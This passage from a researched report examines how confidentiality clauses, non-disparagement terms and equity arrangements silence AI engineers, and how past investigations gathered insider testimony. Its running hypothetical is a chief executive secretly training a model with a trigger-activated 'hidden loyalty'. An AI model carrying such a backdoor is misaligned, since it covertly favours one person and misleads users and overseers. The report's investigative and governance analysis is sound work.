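These terms would still leave the engineer with a contract claim against a company that the chief executive may control. Courts rarely order an employer to take someone back for breach of contract, so the engineer would usually get money instead of the job. A chief executive with something to hide would also resist signing the terms. Auditors should put them in every contract from the start, so that asking for them doesn't imply an accusation.

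## How do nondisclosure agreements and equity keep engineers silent?

An engineer may stay silent long before anyone retaliates, because of a contract they signed when they joined or expect to sign when they leave. AI companies also pay engineers largely in shares or share-like units, which the engineers often cannot sell for years. The contract and the unsold shares might deter even an engineer who has a clear legal right to talk.

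### Four instruments

The core of any nondisclosure agreement is a confidentiality clause, which forbids an engineer from revealing specified information. The engineer who wrote the 400 sample conversations could breach it by showing them to an auditor. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticizing the company, even when the criticism relies only on public facts. Writing online that the chief executive is unfit to run the company could breach this clause, even if the post revealed nothing confidential.

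A release is an agreement, usually signed on leaving, in which an employee gives up legal claims against the company in return for something of value. The fourth instrument, the company's power over equity, requires no promise of silence from the engineer. Vesting is the schedule on which granted shares or units become the employee's own. Even after shares vest, the documents that create them may let the company cancel them, buy them back or decide who may sell, though most people assume vested shares are as safe as salary they have already been paid.

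| Instrument | When it usually takes effect | What it could deter one of the 12 engineers from doing |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality clause | On joining | Showing an auditor the training data |
| Non-disparagement clause | On joining or leaving | Criticising the chief executive in public |
| Release of claims | On leaving | Suing over a dismissal that followed an interview |
| Power over equity | On receiving the shares or units | Anything that might annoy whoever runs the equity plan |

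### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI used all four together until May 2024, when Vox published the company's exit documents. OpenAI (2024) gave one departing employee a letter and a "General Release". The letter required anyone with vested units to sign a release within 60 days to keep them, but the release itself expired after seven days. In return for signing, the employee got only the vested units, which they had already earned.

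The employee could never disparage OpenAI in any way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation, and had to keep the terms of the release secret from everyone except immediate family and legal, tax and accounting advisers. A former engineer therefore could not criticise the company or explain why. If OpenAI established a breach, it could take back the units and recover its legal costs.

Several less conspicuous terms would matter more to an investigator. Employees gave up retaliation and whistleblowing claims, except those that the law does not let people waive. They could still give information to government agencies, but had to waive any money from claims that an agency pursued on their behalf. An engineer could easily read this as giving up a whistleblower award, although another clause mentions only money from OpenAI. The SEC later penalised Foot Locker for similarly offering severance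 in exchange for award rights. The non-disparagement paragraph also required former employees to notify OpenAI's human resources department promptly if a court or agency ordered them to speak. Under a similar term in the hypothetical, the chief executive would learn that a regulator had found a former member of the team.

A separate contract, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which Sam Altman signed, gave the company its power over the units. The units vested over four years, a quarter after the first year and the rest monthly. If a departing employee did not sign a release acceptable to the company within 60 days, all their units were cancelled, including vested ones. The company could also cancel the units of someone it had removed on certain grounds, such as a good-faith judgement that their continued membership would materially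 harm its interests. It could buy out a former employee at fair market value at any time.

The agreement also let the manager of the equity company choose who could take part in tender offers, the organised sales in which staff of a private company can sell their units for cash. According to documents leaked to Vox, OpenAI used this power as a second threat. When one former employee rejected the first release and hired a lawyer, the company dropped its warning that it could cancel his units and instead told him that he could not join future sales unless he signed. An employee in that position might still own $2 million in units but not be allowed to sell any of them.

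Selling the equity privately would not help, because OpenAI warns in a notice on unauthorised transactions that such deals violate its transfer restrictions and may invalidate the equity. Engineers can keep worrying about their equity after they leave, even when nobody has made a threat. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that he was stressed about what would happen to his locked-up vested equity, which he called "this huge proportion of my net worth".

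### One refusal and many signatures

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Time put the equity he risked by refusing at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he could criticise the company but not reveal its secrets.

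Most former employees seem to have decided differently. The Decoder reported that Jacob Hilton, who left on good terms, signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". This suggests that equity rather than loyalty to the company kept him silent, so an investigator should not treat a former engineer's public silence as evidence that nothing happened.

Altman apologised, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that the leaked documents, which carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives, suggested he had known. A busy chief executive may sign a document without reading every clause, so the committee in the hypothetical would also have to find out whether an executive knew what was in a document that bore their name.

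OpenAI soon reversed the policy. In a memo that CNBC saw, it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, or enforce their non-disparagement obligations. It also promised to drop the clause from its standard exit papers. According to the CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, the company made an exception for mutual agreements, in which it had also promised not to criticise the employee. Anyone senior enough to have negotiated one might therefore still have been bound.

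CNBC's account of the memo mentions cancellation but not the company's power to exclude people from sales. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it did not expect this to change, which is weaker than a promise. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reports that few people publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them. Others may have been released but preferred not to discuss it, and an outsider could not tell them apart from people who were still bound.

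### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking the companies to accept four principles. Under the first, companies would stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks and stop threatening critics' vested equity. The second would create an anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. The third calls for a culture that lets staff raise such concerns openly while protecting trade secrets. The fourth would protect people who publicly reveal confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

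Four of the people who signed the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" worked at OpenAI at the time, and all four withheld their names. Six of the seven who gave their names had left the companies they were writing about, and the seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at Google DeepMind. The signatories asked for a general principle and accused no individual, so an engineer whose evidence could remove a chief executive would have more reason to stay anonymous.

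The letter's requests would help a future engineer more than they would help an engineer on the post-training team today. Its first principle covers only "risk-related" criticism, and a company could argue that a slanted answer about its chief executive is embarrassing but not risky. The third principle would help an outside auditor if the auditor counts as an "appropriate independent organization". The company should confirm in writing whether the auditor does before the interviews begin.

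Whistleblowers also took OpenAI's agreements to the SEC. A letter of 1 July 2024 to the agency's chair, described in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, asked for swift and aggressive enforcement on behalf of "one or more" anonymous people. The law firm KKC's press release *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) called the contracts illegal and argued that they blocked staff from raising safety concerns with federal regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to Altman, concerned that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures (Grassley, 2024).

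The exit release that Vox published expressly let people talk to agencies, which is a point in OpenAI's favour. But that permission was in a long document that also required secrecy and put their equity units at risk. Few people with seven days to decide whether to sign would have found it reassuring.

### The protest at Google DeepMind

The Washington Post reported on 3 November 2026 that Google DeepMind staff in Britain were protesting a contract clause that banned them for life from criticising Google. The dispute followed the October resignation of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who objected to Google's military work (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). After she spoke publicly despite the clause, colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar wording.

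Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Many had accepted the clause as a condition of getting the job, whereas OpenAI gave people the release only when they left. Someone joining a company can at least turn down the offer, but they have little idea yet what they might want to criticise.

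Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees. It removed the post-employment ban from new contracts but left existing ones unchanged, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) adds that the protesters want Google to delete the clause from existing contracts too, so that they do not have to rely on Google's statement about how it will use the clause.

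Their caution seems reasonable. Google's promise covers only former employees, so current staff remain bound, and a later executive could interpret the promise differently. In the hypothetical, all 12 engineers still work for the company, and the executive making such a promise might be the person under investigation.

Liguori had been ready to lose her job over her activism, but she told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that "being sued by Google is different". Engineers can estimate the cost of losing a job from their own pay, but the cost of being sued by one of the world's richest companies has no obvious upper limit.

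### Which clauses will courts refuse to enforce?

A private contract cannot excuse a witness from obeying a subpoena or stop anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. SEC Rule 21F-17 also forbids companies to impede such reports. In other cases, whether a contract can legally prevent an engineer from speaking depends on where the engineer works, what they reveal and to whom.

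The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer could therefore give the SEC the 400 conversations, even if they reveal valuable training methods. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or they cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee who was not told.

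The immunity does not excuse breaking into a restricted folder. The statute refers to liability under trade-secret law and does not mention breach of contract. The immunity may also fail to prevent an expensive lawsuit. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance employee who had given company documents to his lawyer invoked the immunity, but a federal judge let the company's claim go ahead because it was too early to tell what the employee had taken and why.

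An outside auditor is not a government official and is usually not a lawyer. But the statute covers disclosures that reach an official indirectly, so an engineer who gave the auditor a file to pass to the SEC could argue that the statute protects them. Giving the file directly to the SEC or to their own lawyer would be much safer.

California also forbids employers from using non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from disclosing workplace conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful. A company that offers an exit agreement there must tell the employee that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven calendar days would usually just meet that minimum.

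Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids a contract term to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can concern dangers to health and safety as well as breaches of the law. The DeepMind clause therefore could not lawfully prevent every warning about AI risks. It might still apply to a former engineer who said that Google's products were bad or its leaders greedy, because British law does not protect all public criticism.

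The hidden loyalty is an awkward case under all these rules. An engineer who reports it as possible fraud has good arguments against both secrecy and non-disparagement clauses, but an engineer who thinks it is wrong and cannot name a law it breaks has fewer. If the second engineer gives a newspaper the story and part of the training data, a court might well enforce the confidentiality clause against them.

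### Why unenforceable clauses still deter

Few engineers would work through these distinctions before deciding whether to talk. One DeepMind employee told the Washington Post that if the lifetime clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". The clause alone does not prove that Google intended this, but it can intimidate employees whether or not Google meant it to.

An engineer who is sure to win a lawsuit still has to go through the case. If there is a 10% chance that the company sues and a defence would cost $300,000, speaking has an expected cost of $30,000 for the engineer, unless they can recover their legal fees. The engineer may also overestimate both numbers, especially if the agreement forbids them to discuss its terms with colleagues who might know better.

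Evidence on a different kind of clause, the noncompete, which forbids people to join a competitor, suggests that workers often comply with contract terms even when a court would not enforce them. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, used a large survey of American workers and found that noncompetes discouraged workers from changing jobs even in states whose courts would not enforce the clauses. Workers' beliefs about whether their employer would sue helped to explain this.

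Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) studied nondisclosure agreements more directly in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*. California, New Jersey and Illinois had passed laws limiting the use of such agreements to hide unlawful conduct such as harassment. The researchers compared reviews on Glassdoor, where staff rate their employers anonymously, before and after the laws took effect, with other states as a control group. Afterward, reviewers gave employers lower ratings and mentioned harassment more often, which suggests that the agreements had been suppressing criticism.

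Publicity about the new laws may have encouraged some of the additional complaints, and a website review is much less risky than testimony about a chief executive. But the reviewers were anonymous, which should have made the agreements hard to enforce against them. If the agreements still deterred them, they probably have a stronger effect on an engineer whose name the investigator knows.

Gitau and colleagues see a related gap in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The Act would stop a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure, but would do little for the larger group who never come forward because they believe the agreement binds them. Gitau and colleagues propose a ban on the restrictive clauses themselves, modelled on the SEC's rule.

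### Stock options and whistleblowing

In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Call, Kedia and Rajgopal investigated whether companies use equity to discourage whistleblowers. They studied stock options, which let the holder buy shares later at a fixed price. They compared the options that companies gave ordinary employees in years of alleged financial misreporting with the same companies' grants in other years and with grants at other companies.

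Companies accused of misreporting gave ordinary employees more stock options while the misreporting was going on. Those that gave more options were also less likely to face allegations from a whistleblower. An employee with options has a reason to stay quiet, because news of fraud would lower the share price and might make the options worthless.

The study cannot show that managers granted the options to buy silence. A company that exaggerates its profits may also look successful, hire aggressively and pay generously for ordinary reasons. The researchers could count only whistleblowing that became known, so they would have missed private complaints to managers. But they also compared the same companies across different years, which makes the pattern harder to dismiss as a difference between generous and stingy employers.

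AI engineers now receive shares or units more often than options, which weakens the parallel slightly, because a 10% fall in the share price can make an option worthless but takes only 10% off the value of a share. Still, an engineer's holdings can be so large that even a modest fall costs them a lot. If news of the hidden loyalty cut the share price by 10%, an engineer with $2 million of vested shares would lose $200,000 even if they stayed anonymous and kept their job. The other 11 engineers would lose money too, and some might blame the witness.

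### What could talking cost?

The larger risk for an engineer is losing unvested equity through dismissal. Equity makes up 44% to 57% of the $557,000 median pay that Gitau and colleagues cite for Anthropic's engineers. Suppose an engineer has two years of grants left to vest at that yearly rate and would lose them all if dismissed. If talking to the investigator raises the chance of dismissal by 30 percentage points, the expected loss is about $147,000 to $190,000.

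expected cost = annual pay × equity share × unvested years × increase in chance of dismissal

| | If equity is 44% of pay | If equity is 57% of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Equity earned each year | $245,000 | $317,000 |
| Two unvested years | $490,000 | $635,000 |
| Expected cost of talking | $147,000 | $190,000 |
| Expected cost if the share price doubles | $294,000 | $381,000 |

The expected cost is proportional to the 30-point increase, which is an assumption. With a 10-point increase, it would be about $49,000 to $63,000 at the original share price. The estimate also leaves out lost salary and assumes that no new employer would replace the lost grants. In a strong job market, another AI company might well replace them, but perhaps not for an engineer known for testifying against their last chief executive.

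Engineers at OpenAI may have more to lose. Fortune (2026) reported that stock-based compensation there averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people. An engineer with two years of unvested stock at that rate would have $3 million at risk, and a 30-percentage-point increase in the chance of dismissal would cost them $900,000 in expectation. Very large grants to a few people can raise the average, so a typical engineer there probably has less at risk.

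Engineers may fear the loss more than the expected cost implies. An engineer who plans to buy a house with the shares would probably not accept a 30% chance of losing $635,000 in exchange for $190,000. Seniority makes this worse, because the engineers most likely to have heard the chief executive's order are also likely to have the largest grants.

The timing of vesting also affects the decision. Under OpenAI's 2023 schedule, an engineer interviewed in their eleventh month had no vested units from their first grant, but a quarter of it would vest a few weeks later. An investigator who can safely wait might learn more from that engineer after the anniversary. If the logs will expire before then, the committee should protect the grant instead of waiting.

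### What could the engineer recover?

An engineer who wins a retaliation case may not get lost equity back. Gitau and colleagues find little settled law on whether double back pay includes unvested equity. They note that courts have allowed people to recover equity as damages in employment disputes while treating its value as speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, a California appeals court held that stock options are not "wages". The decision makes lost options harder to claim under laws that protect wages, though it does not rule out damages for breach of contract.

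If the engineer with the median pay were out of work for two years, they would lose $1,114,000, including equity. Double back pay that counts equity would be about $2.2 million. If the court counted only cash, the award would be between $958,000 and $1.25 million, or 86% to 112% of the loss. If the share price had doubled in the meantime, the same cash-based award would cover only 55% to 78% of the loss. An engineer who lost the case would get nothing.

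A whistleblower award can be much larger than what an engineer stands to lose by speaking. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a successful case to people whose original information led to it, provided the sanctions exceed $1 million. An engineer who faced an expected loss of $190,000 and thought they had a 5% chance of an award would need it to be about $3.8 million to break even. For an award that size, the SEC would have to collect roughly $13 million from the company at the 30% rate, or $38 million at the 10% rate.

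A fine large enough to qualify an engineer for an award is possible if the company misled investors, but an award will seldom be the best reason to talk. Foot Locker's penalty, for example, would have been too small, and awards can take years to arrive. A chief executive's lawyers would also tell a jury that the engineer stood to gain millions of dollars from the accusation, so the committee should rely on records wherever it can.

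An engineer who reports internally first can help protect their chance of an award by going to the SEC within 120 days. The agency can then treat the information as if it had arrived on the day of the internal report. Someone who told the special committee on 1 June would have until 29 September.

### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. A competitor could save months of work by learning how a company scores its model's answers, and a foreign intelligence service would value a description of how the company guards its most capable models. The "Right to Warn" signatories accepted this and asked for freedom to discuss risks "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected".

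Secrecy can also protect the public during an investigation like the one in the hypothetical. If an engineer published the exact phrase that triggered the model's hidden loyalty, anyone could exploit it before the company had repaired the model. The auditor should therefore inspect the training data on a secure company machine that the committee controls, and leave the phrase out of any public report until the model is repaired.

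These reasons support a confidentiality clause with an exception for investigators and the government. They give little support to a non-disparagement clause, because an engineer can criticise a chief executive without revealing anything a competitor or spy could use. A better argument for non-disparagement is that people who settle a dispute may want to stop attacking each other. For example, a company might pay a departing manager $100,000 in severance, and both might promise not to criticise the other for a year. That seems fair if the manager can refuse the deal without losing anything they have already earned, and if both remain free to talk to investigators. OpenAI's 2024 release agreement did not meet the first condition.

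### Waivers, trustees and accelerated vesting

The cheapest remedy is a written waiver that names the auditor. A general statement that the company "supports cooperation" would leave an engineer wondering whether it covers the training data. A better waiver could read:

> Every current and former member of the post-training team may give the named auditor any information or document about changes to the model's training. The company will not treat this as a breach of any confidentiality, non-disparagement or exit agreement. No one's shares or units will be cancelled, bought back or excluded from a sale because of it. You do not have to tell the company that you have spoken to the auditor. Only the special committee can withdraw this waiver, and withdrawing it will not affect anything you have already disclosed.

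The right people must sign the waiver. OpenAI's 2024 release agreement required the chief operating officer's written consent before anyone disclosed proprietary information, which would be little use to an engineer if that officer were under suspicion. A separate legal entity, not the employer, issued the equity units, and Altman signed for the issuer's manager. A waiver from the employer alone might not have stopped the issuer from excluding a witness from the next sale of units. The committee should therefore find every company that has a contract with the engineers and get a waiver from each.

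A waiver removes the legal threat, but the company could still stop engineers' equity from vesting by dismissing them for an ordinary-looking reason. To prevent this, the company could transfer the engineers' unvested shares to an independent trustee, who would release them on the normal schedule, even after a dismissal, unless the independent directors certified serious misconduct unrelated to the interviews. For the 12 engineers, two years of equity at Anthropic's median would be worth about $5.9 million to $7.6 million. Unlike cash, deposited shares would keep pace with the share price. But the transfer may need changes to the equity plan and could create a tax bill, so it would be hard to arrange in the first week of an investigation.

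Accelerated vesting is simpler. The company could promise that if it dismisses any team member within two years of the interviews without the independent directors' prior approval, all of that person's unvested equity vests at once. An engineer who fully trusted this promise would no longer face the expected loss of $147,000 to $190,000. An engineer who thought the company had only an even chance of honouring it would still face half that loss. Some engineers might try to get themselves dismissed to collect the shares early, which is one reason to let the directors approve dismissals for real misconduct.

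Gitau and colleagues suggest that accelerated vesting could also work as an incentive to report, like the SEC's awards. This is riskier in an investigation that depends on testimony. If the only engineer who says they heard the order receives $600,000 of shares early for saying so, the chief executive can easily argue that the engineer said it for the money. The committee should give all 12 engineers the same protection, whatever they say in the interview, with shares vesting early only after a dismissal.

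| Remedy | Who would normally grant it | Who should grant it if the chief executive is suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver of secrecy and non-disparagement clauses | Management or the legal department | The special committee, under a board resolution |
| Waiver of powers over vested equity | Whoever manages the equity plan or holding company | Independent directors with authority over that plan or company |
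| Shares held by a trustee | The board, with any consents the plan requires | Independent directors, who also choose the trustee |
| Accelerated vesting | The board or its compensation committee | Independent directors, excluding anyone the chief executive can remove |

The board resolution that creates the special committee should expressly give it these powers, since a committee authorized only to investigate might be unable to change an equity plan. A chief executive with enough votes to replace the directors could dissolve the committee and try to revoke its promises. The committee should therefore put the waivers in binding contracts with each engineer, signed before the interviews begin.

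An external auditor cannot grant any of these protections. If no independent director will grant them, the auditor should tell the engineers so before asking about the training data, and remind them that they do not need the company's permission to report a suspected violation of law to the government.

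## How have interviews worked in past cases of executive wrongdoing?

Tips expose more workplace fraud than any other method, and employees send most of them. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. *2026 ACFE Fraud Report Insights* (2026), a summary by the accounting firm Brady Ware, reports that "employee tips" detected 43% of the cases. That figure probably includes all tips, since ACFE found that 55% of tips came from employees and almost a third from customers and vendors. If so, employees' tips exposed about 24% of the cases.

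Frauds by owners and executives cost the most. ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* puts their median loss at about $475,000, more than nine times the median for ordinary employees. ASIS International's *Analyzing the Occupational Fraud Problem* (2024) reported that owners and executives committed 19% of the frauds in the previous edition. The larger losses do not show that executives hide fraud better, because executives also control more money than their staff. A chief executive who altered a model without taking any money might not appear in these statistics.

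*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examines reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19% of the frauds, compared with 16% for industry regulators, 14% each for auditors and the media, and 6% for the SEC. In the version published in 2010, 82% of the employee whistleblowers whose names became known said that their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

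Employees revealed a much larger share of frauds in health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards influenced detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits.

Insiders also seem to help regulators after a case opens. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde, 2018) found that cases involving a whistleblower began sooner and ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences for executives. Whistleblowers may have supplied better evidence, but people may also be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would have led to heavier penalties anyway.

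All these studies leave out fraud that nobody discovered. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected. They based this on how many more frauds came to light among the clients of Arthur Andersen after the accounting firm collapsed in 2002, when those clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny. At that rate, if employees reveal 19% of detected frauds, they reveal about 6% of all frauds. Employees may have known about many of the others and kept quiet.

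The best-known cases are even less representative. At Volkswagen and FTX, most of the engineers who explained the software did so after other evidence had exposed the problem.

### Volkswagen

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers designing a diesel engine for the American market realised that it could not meet the emissions limits and still satisfy customers. They decided to use software that detected laboratory tests and fully controlled nitrogen oxide emissions only during those tests. Volkswagen admitted this in a statement of facts that accompanied its guilty plea in the United States in 2017. According to the statement, some lower-level engineers objected in autumn 2006 and raised the matter with a supervisor. The supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

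A confidential interview with one of those engineers in 2007 might have exposed the scheme before it reached about 11 million cars. Instead, outside researchers at West Virginia University found the first evidence when they tested two Volkswagen diesels on the road. They reported in 2014 that one emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. California's regulators spent more than a year asking why, and Volkswagen staff gave them false technical explanations. In August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told the regulators that the cars behaved differently during tests.

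Volkswagen then prepared a litigation hold, but before the company issued it, one of its lawyers made remarks that several employees understood as a suggestion to delete files. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents, although investigators later recovered many of them. A special committee that had already copied the records would lose little if employees deleted files after such a hint.

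#### The amnesty and the Jones Day interviews

In late October 2015, Volkswagen offered staff an amnesty. Employees who disclosed everything they knew by 30 November would not lose their jobs or have to pay the company damages, though it could move them to other work. The company could not protect them from prosecutors. The offer covered only employees on union-negotiated pay, which excluded senior managers. German media reported that about 50 people came forward.

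The deadline gave people a reason to speak before their colleagues did, and the exclusion stopped the managers most responsible from escaping dismissal by confessing. But the exclusion also meant that the people most likely to have dealt with top executives had no reason to talk. In the hypothetical, a similar offer would probably get the engineer who wrote the 400 sample conversations to talk, but not the team lead who passed on the order. The special committee could extend the offer to everyone except the person who gave the original order. It should ask for the truth rather than for evidence against a particular person, because an engineer afraid of dismissal might otherwise invent an instruction from above.

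Volkswagen's supervisory board, which oversees management in a German company, also hired the American law firm Jones Day to investigate. The firm conducted about 700 interviews, and Volkswagen shared the firm's findings with the US Justice Department. Volkswagen had planned to publish interim findings in 2016 but did not, and later said there would be no written final report. The public got the statement of facts, which refers to the supervisors by letters instead of names. Nobody outside the investigation can compare what individual engineers said or check whether their accounts were independent.

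In March 2017, Munich prosecutors investigating Audi searched the Munich office of Jones Day, Volkswagen's law firm, and seized files from the internal investigation, including interview records. Volkswagen and Jones Day complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which rejected their complaints in 2018. Volkswagen was not a suspect in the Munich case, so it could not rely on the protection that German law gives to a suspect's communications with defence lawyers. Jones Day, as an American firm, could not invoke the German constitutional rights it claimed.

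Prosecutors could take the interview notes without Volkswagen's consent. Few engineers would have guessed this, and one who had heard an Upjohn warning might have expected Volkswagen to choose whether to hand the notes over. If some of the 12 engineers work abroad, the committee needs local legal advice before it decides where to hold the interviews and store the notes.

#### How far up did the evidence reach?

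The software was strong evidence of deception. *How They Did It* (Contag et al., 2017) analysed the code from cars' engine computers and showed how it recognised a test. The code could not show which executives knew about the deception, so prosecutors needed witnesses and messages.

James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, pleaded guilty in 2016 and cooperated with American prosecutors. They recommended three years in prison, but the judge gave him 40 months. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had dealt with American regulators, received seven years. In Germany, former Audi chief executive Rupert Stadler admitted in 2023 that he had allowed sales to continue after the scandal broke, and received a suspended sentence. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced one of them, the former head of diesel development,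 to four and a half years in prison.

American prosecutors charged Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until September 2015, with conspiring to mislead regulators. They alleged that he learned of the cheating by July 2015 at the latest and agreed to keep concealing it. They did not allege that he had ordered the software. Winterkorn denied wrongdoing. His German trial opened in September 2024 but stopped because of his health, and no court had decided what he knew by the time of the Braunschweig verdicts. Even with hundreds of interviews, a guilty plea by the company and readable code, investigators could prove who built the software much more easily than what Winterkorn knew.

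### FTX

FTX is the closest parallel to the hypothetical. Two senior engineers testified that the chief executive had told them to change the software to favour another business he owned.

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and owned most of Alameda Research, a firm that traded on it. FTX normally sold a customer's holdings automatically if the account was about to run out of money. In 2019, its engineers added a setting called "allow_negative", which let Alameda's balance fall below zero without triggering a sale. Alameda also received a credit line that grew to $65 billion, while other trading firms usually had credit lines in the millions or tens of millions. Alameda eventually used these privileges to take about $8 billion of customers' money.

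Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, and Nishad Singh, its director of engineering, both knew about the setting. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2023 that employees at LedgerX, a company FTX had bought, also found Alameda's exemption in the code in 2022 and raised it with managers. FTX kept using it. Those employees could have told an investigator where to look, even though they had not heard Bankman-Fried give any order.

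#### Why did the engineers talk?

FTX collapsed in November 2022. Wang met American prosecutors within days of returning from the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, and pleaded guilty that December. Singh pleaded guilty in February 2023. Both signed cooperation agreements, under which a defendant admits their crimes, answers prosecutors' questions truthfully and testifies if asked. Prosecutors then tell the judge how much the defendant helped. The judge can impose a much lighter sentence but does not have to, as Liang found in the Volkswagen case.

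| Witness | Job | Arrangement with prosecutors | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Wang | Chief technology officer of FTX | Guilty plea to four charges, and cooperation | No prison |
| Nishad Singh | Director of engineering at FTX | Guilty plea to six charges, and cooperation | No prison |
| Caroline Ellison | Chief executive of Alameda | Guilty plea to seven charges, and cooperation | Two years in prison |
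| Adam Yedidia | Software developer at FTX | Immunity for his testimony | Not charged |

Yedidia resembles the engineer who wrote the 400 sample conversations. Yedidia testified under immunity because he feared he had unknowingly written code that contributed to a crime. In mid-2022 he had noticed that Alameda owed FTX's customers about $8 billion, and had asked Bankman-Fried about it. An engineer who did part of the work can therefore be an important witness without having joined a conspiracy, but may need immunity before talking about it.

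A special committee could not have offered these deals. Wang and Singh also had little reason left to protect the company. FTX was bankrupt, Bankman-Fried no longer controlled their careers, and their shares were almost worthless. The engineers in the hypothetical would have to decide whether to cooperate while their chief executive was still in charge and their equity might be worth millions.

#### How did the records support them?

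Wang testified that Bankman-Fried had instructed the engineers to give Alameda its special privileges. Prosecutors used code and database entries to show the jury that FTX had enabled the setting for Alameda on 31 July 2019. That day, Bankman-Fried tweeted that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's".

These records confirmed that the privileges existed and that the public statement was false. They did not record what Bankman-Fried had said to the engineers, so the evidence that he gave the order was mainly testimony. Bankman-Fried testified that he had asked for a safeguard after a software error nearly closed Alameda's positions, and that he had not known how the engineers implemented it. Exchanges sometimes need protection against such errors, so the setting, taken alone, could have had an innocent purpose.

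Later events made that explanation harder to believe. Wang said that Bankman-Fried had told him Alameda's negative balance was acceptable as long as it was smaller than FTX's revenue. When Wang later found that the balance exceeded the revenue, Bankman-Fried gave him another reason it was acceptable. An investigator in the hypothetical should likewise ask what the chief executive did when somebody reported an unexpected effect of the training change. An executive who had wanted only to stop false rumours would presumably want to know if the model had begun to favour them over the board.

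Because Wang, Singh and Ellison had made deals with prosecutors, Bankman-Fried's lawyers could object that they had blamed him to avoid prison. Prosecutors could partly answer this with a recording that someone present had made of an Alameda staff meeting on 9 November 2022, before Ellison had reached any agreement with them. At the meeting, Ellison told employees that the firm had used FTX customers' money. When an employee asked who had decided to do this, she named Bankman-Fried.

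The recording was valuable because of its date. If an engineer in the hypothetical messaged a friend in March about the order, that message would help show that the engineer had not invented the story in June to qualify for an amnesty. The investigator should therefore ask every witness whom they told at the time and whether they wrote anything down.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of all seven charges in November 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The code and testimony resemble the combination that raised the probability to 94% in the earlier corroboration calculation, but Wang and Singh's accounts were not fully independent, because they had worked together for years and both wanted leniency. The case also does not show that two engineers and a log are always enough, since prosecutors had financial records, other witnesses and billions of dollars in missing money.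 A hidden loyalty in an AI model might leave no victim with an obvious loss, and nobody could read it in the model's weights the way prosecutors read FTX's code.

### OpenAI's review of Sam Altman's removal

The people interviewed in OpenAI's investigation of Sam Altman already knew that he was back in charge. On 17 November 2023, the board removed him as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The company then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review these events, and two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, supervised the review.

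OpenAI published a short summary of WilmerHale's review in March 2024. WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the board's decision to remove him to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors and customers. It also criticised the board for acting too quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

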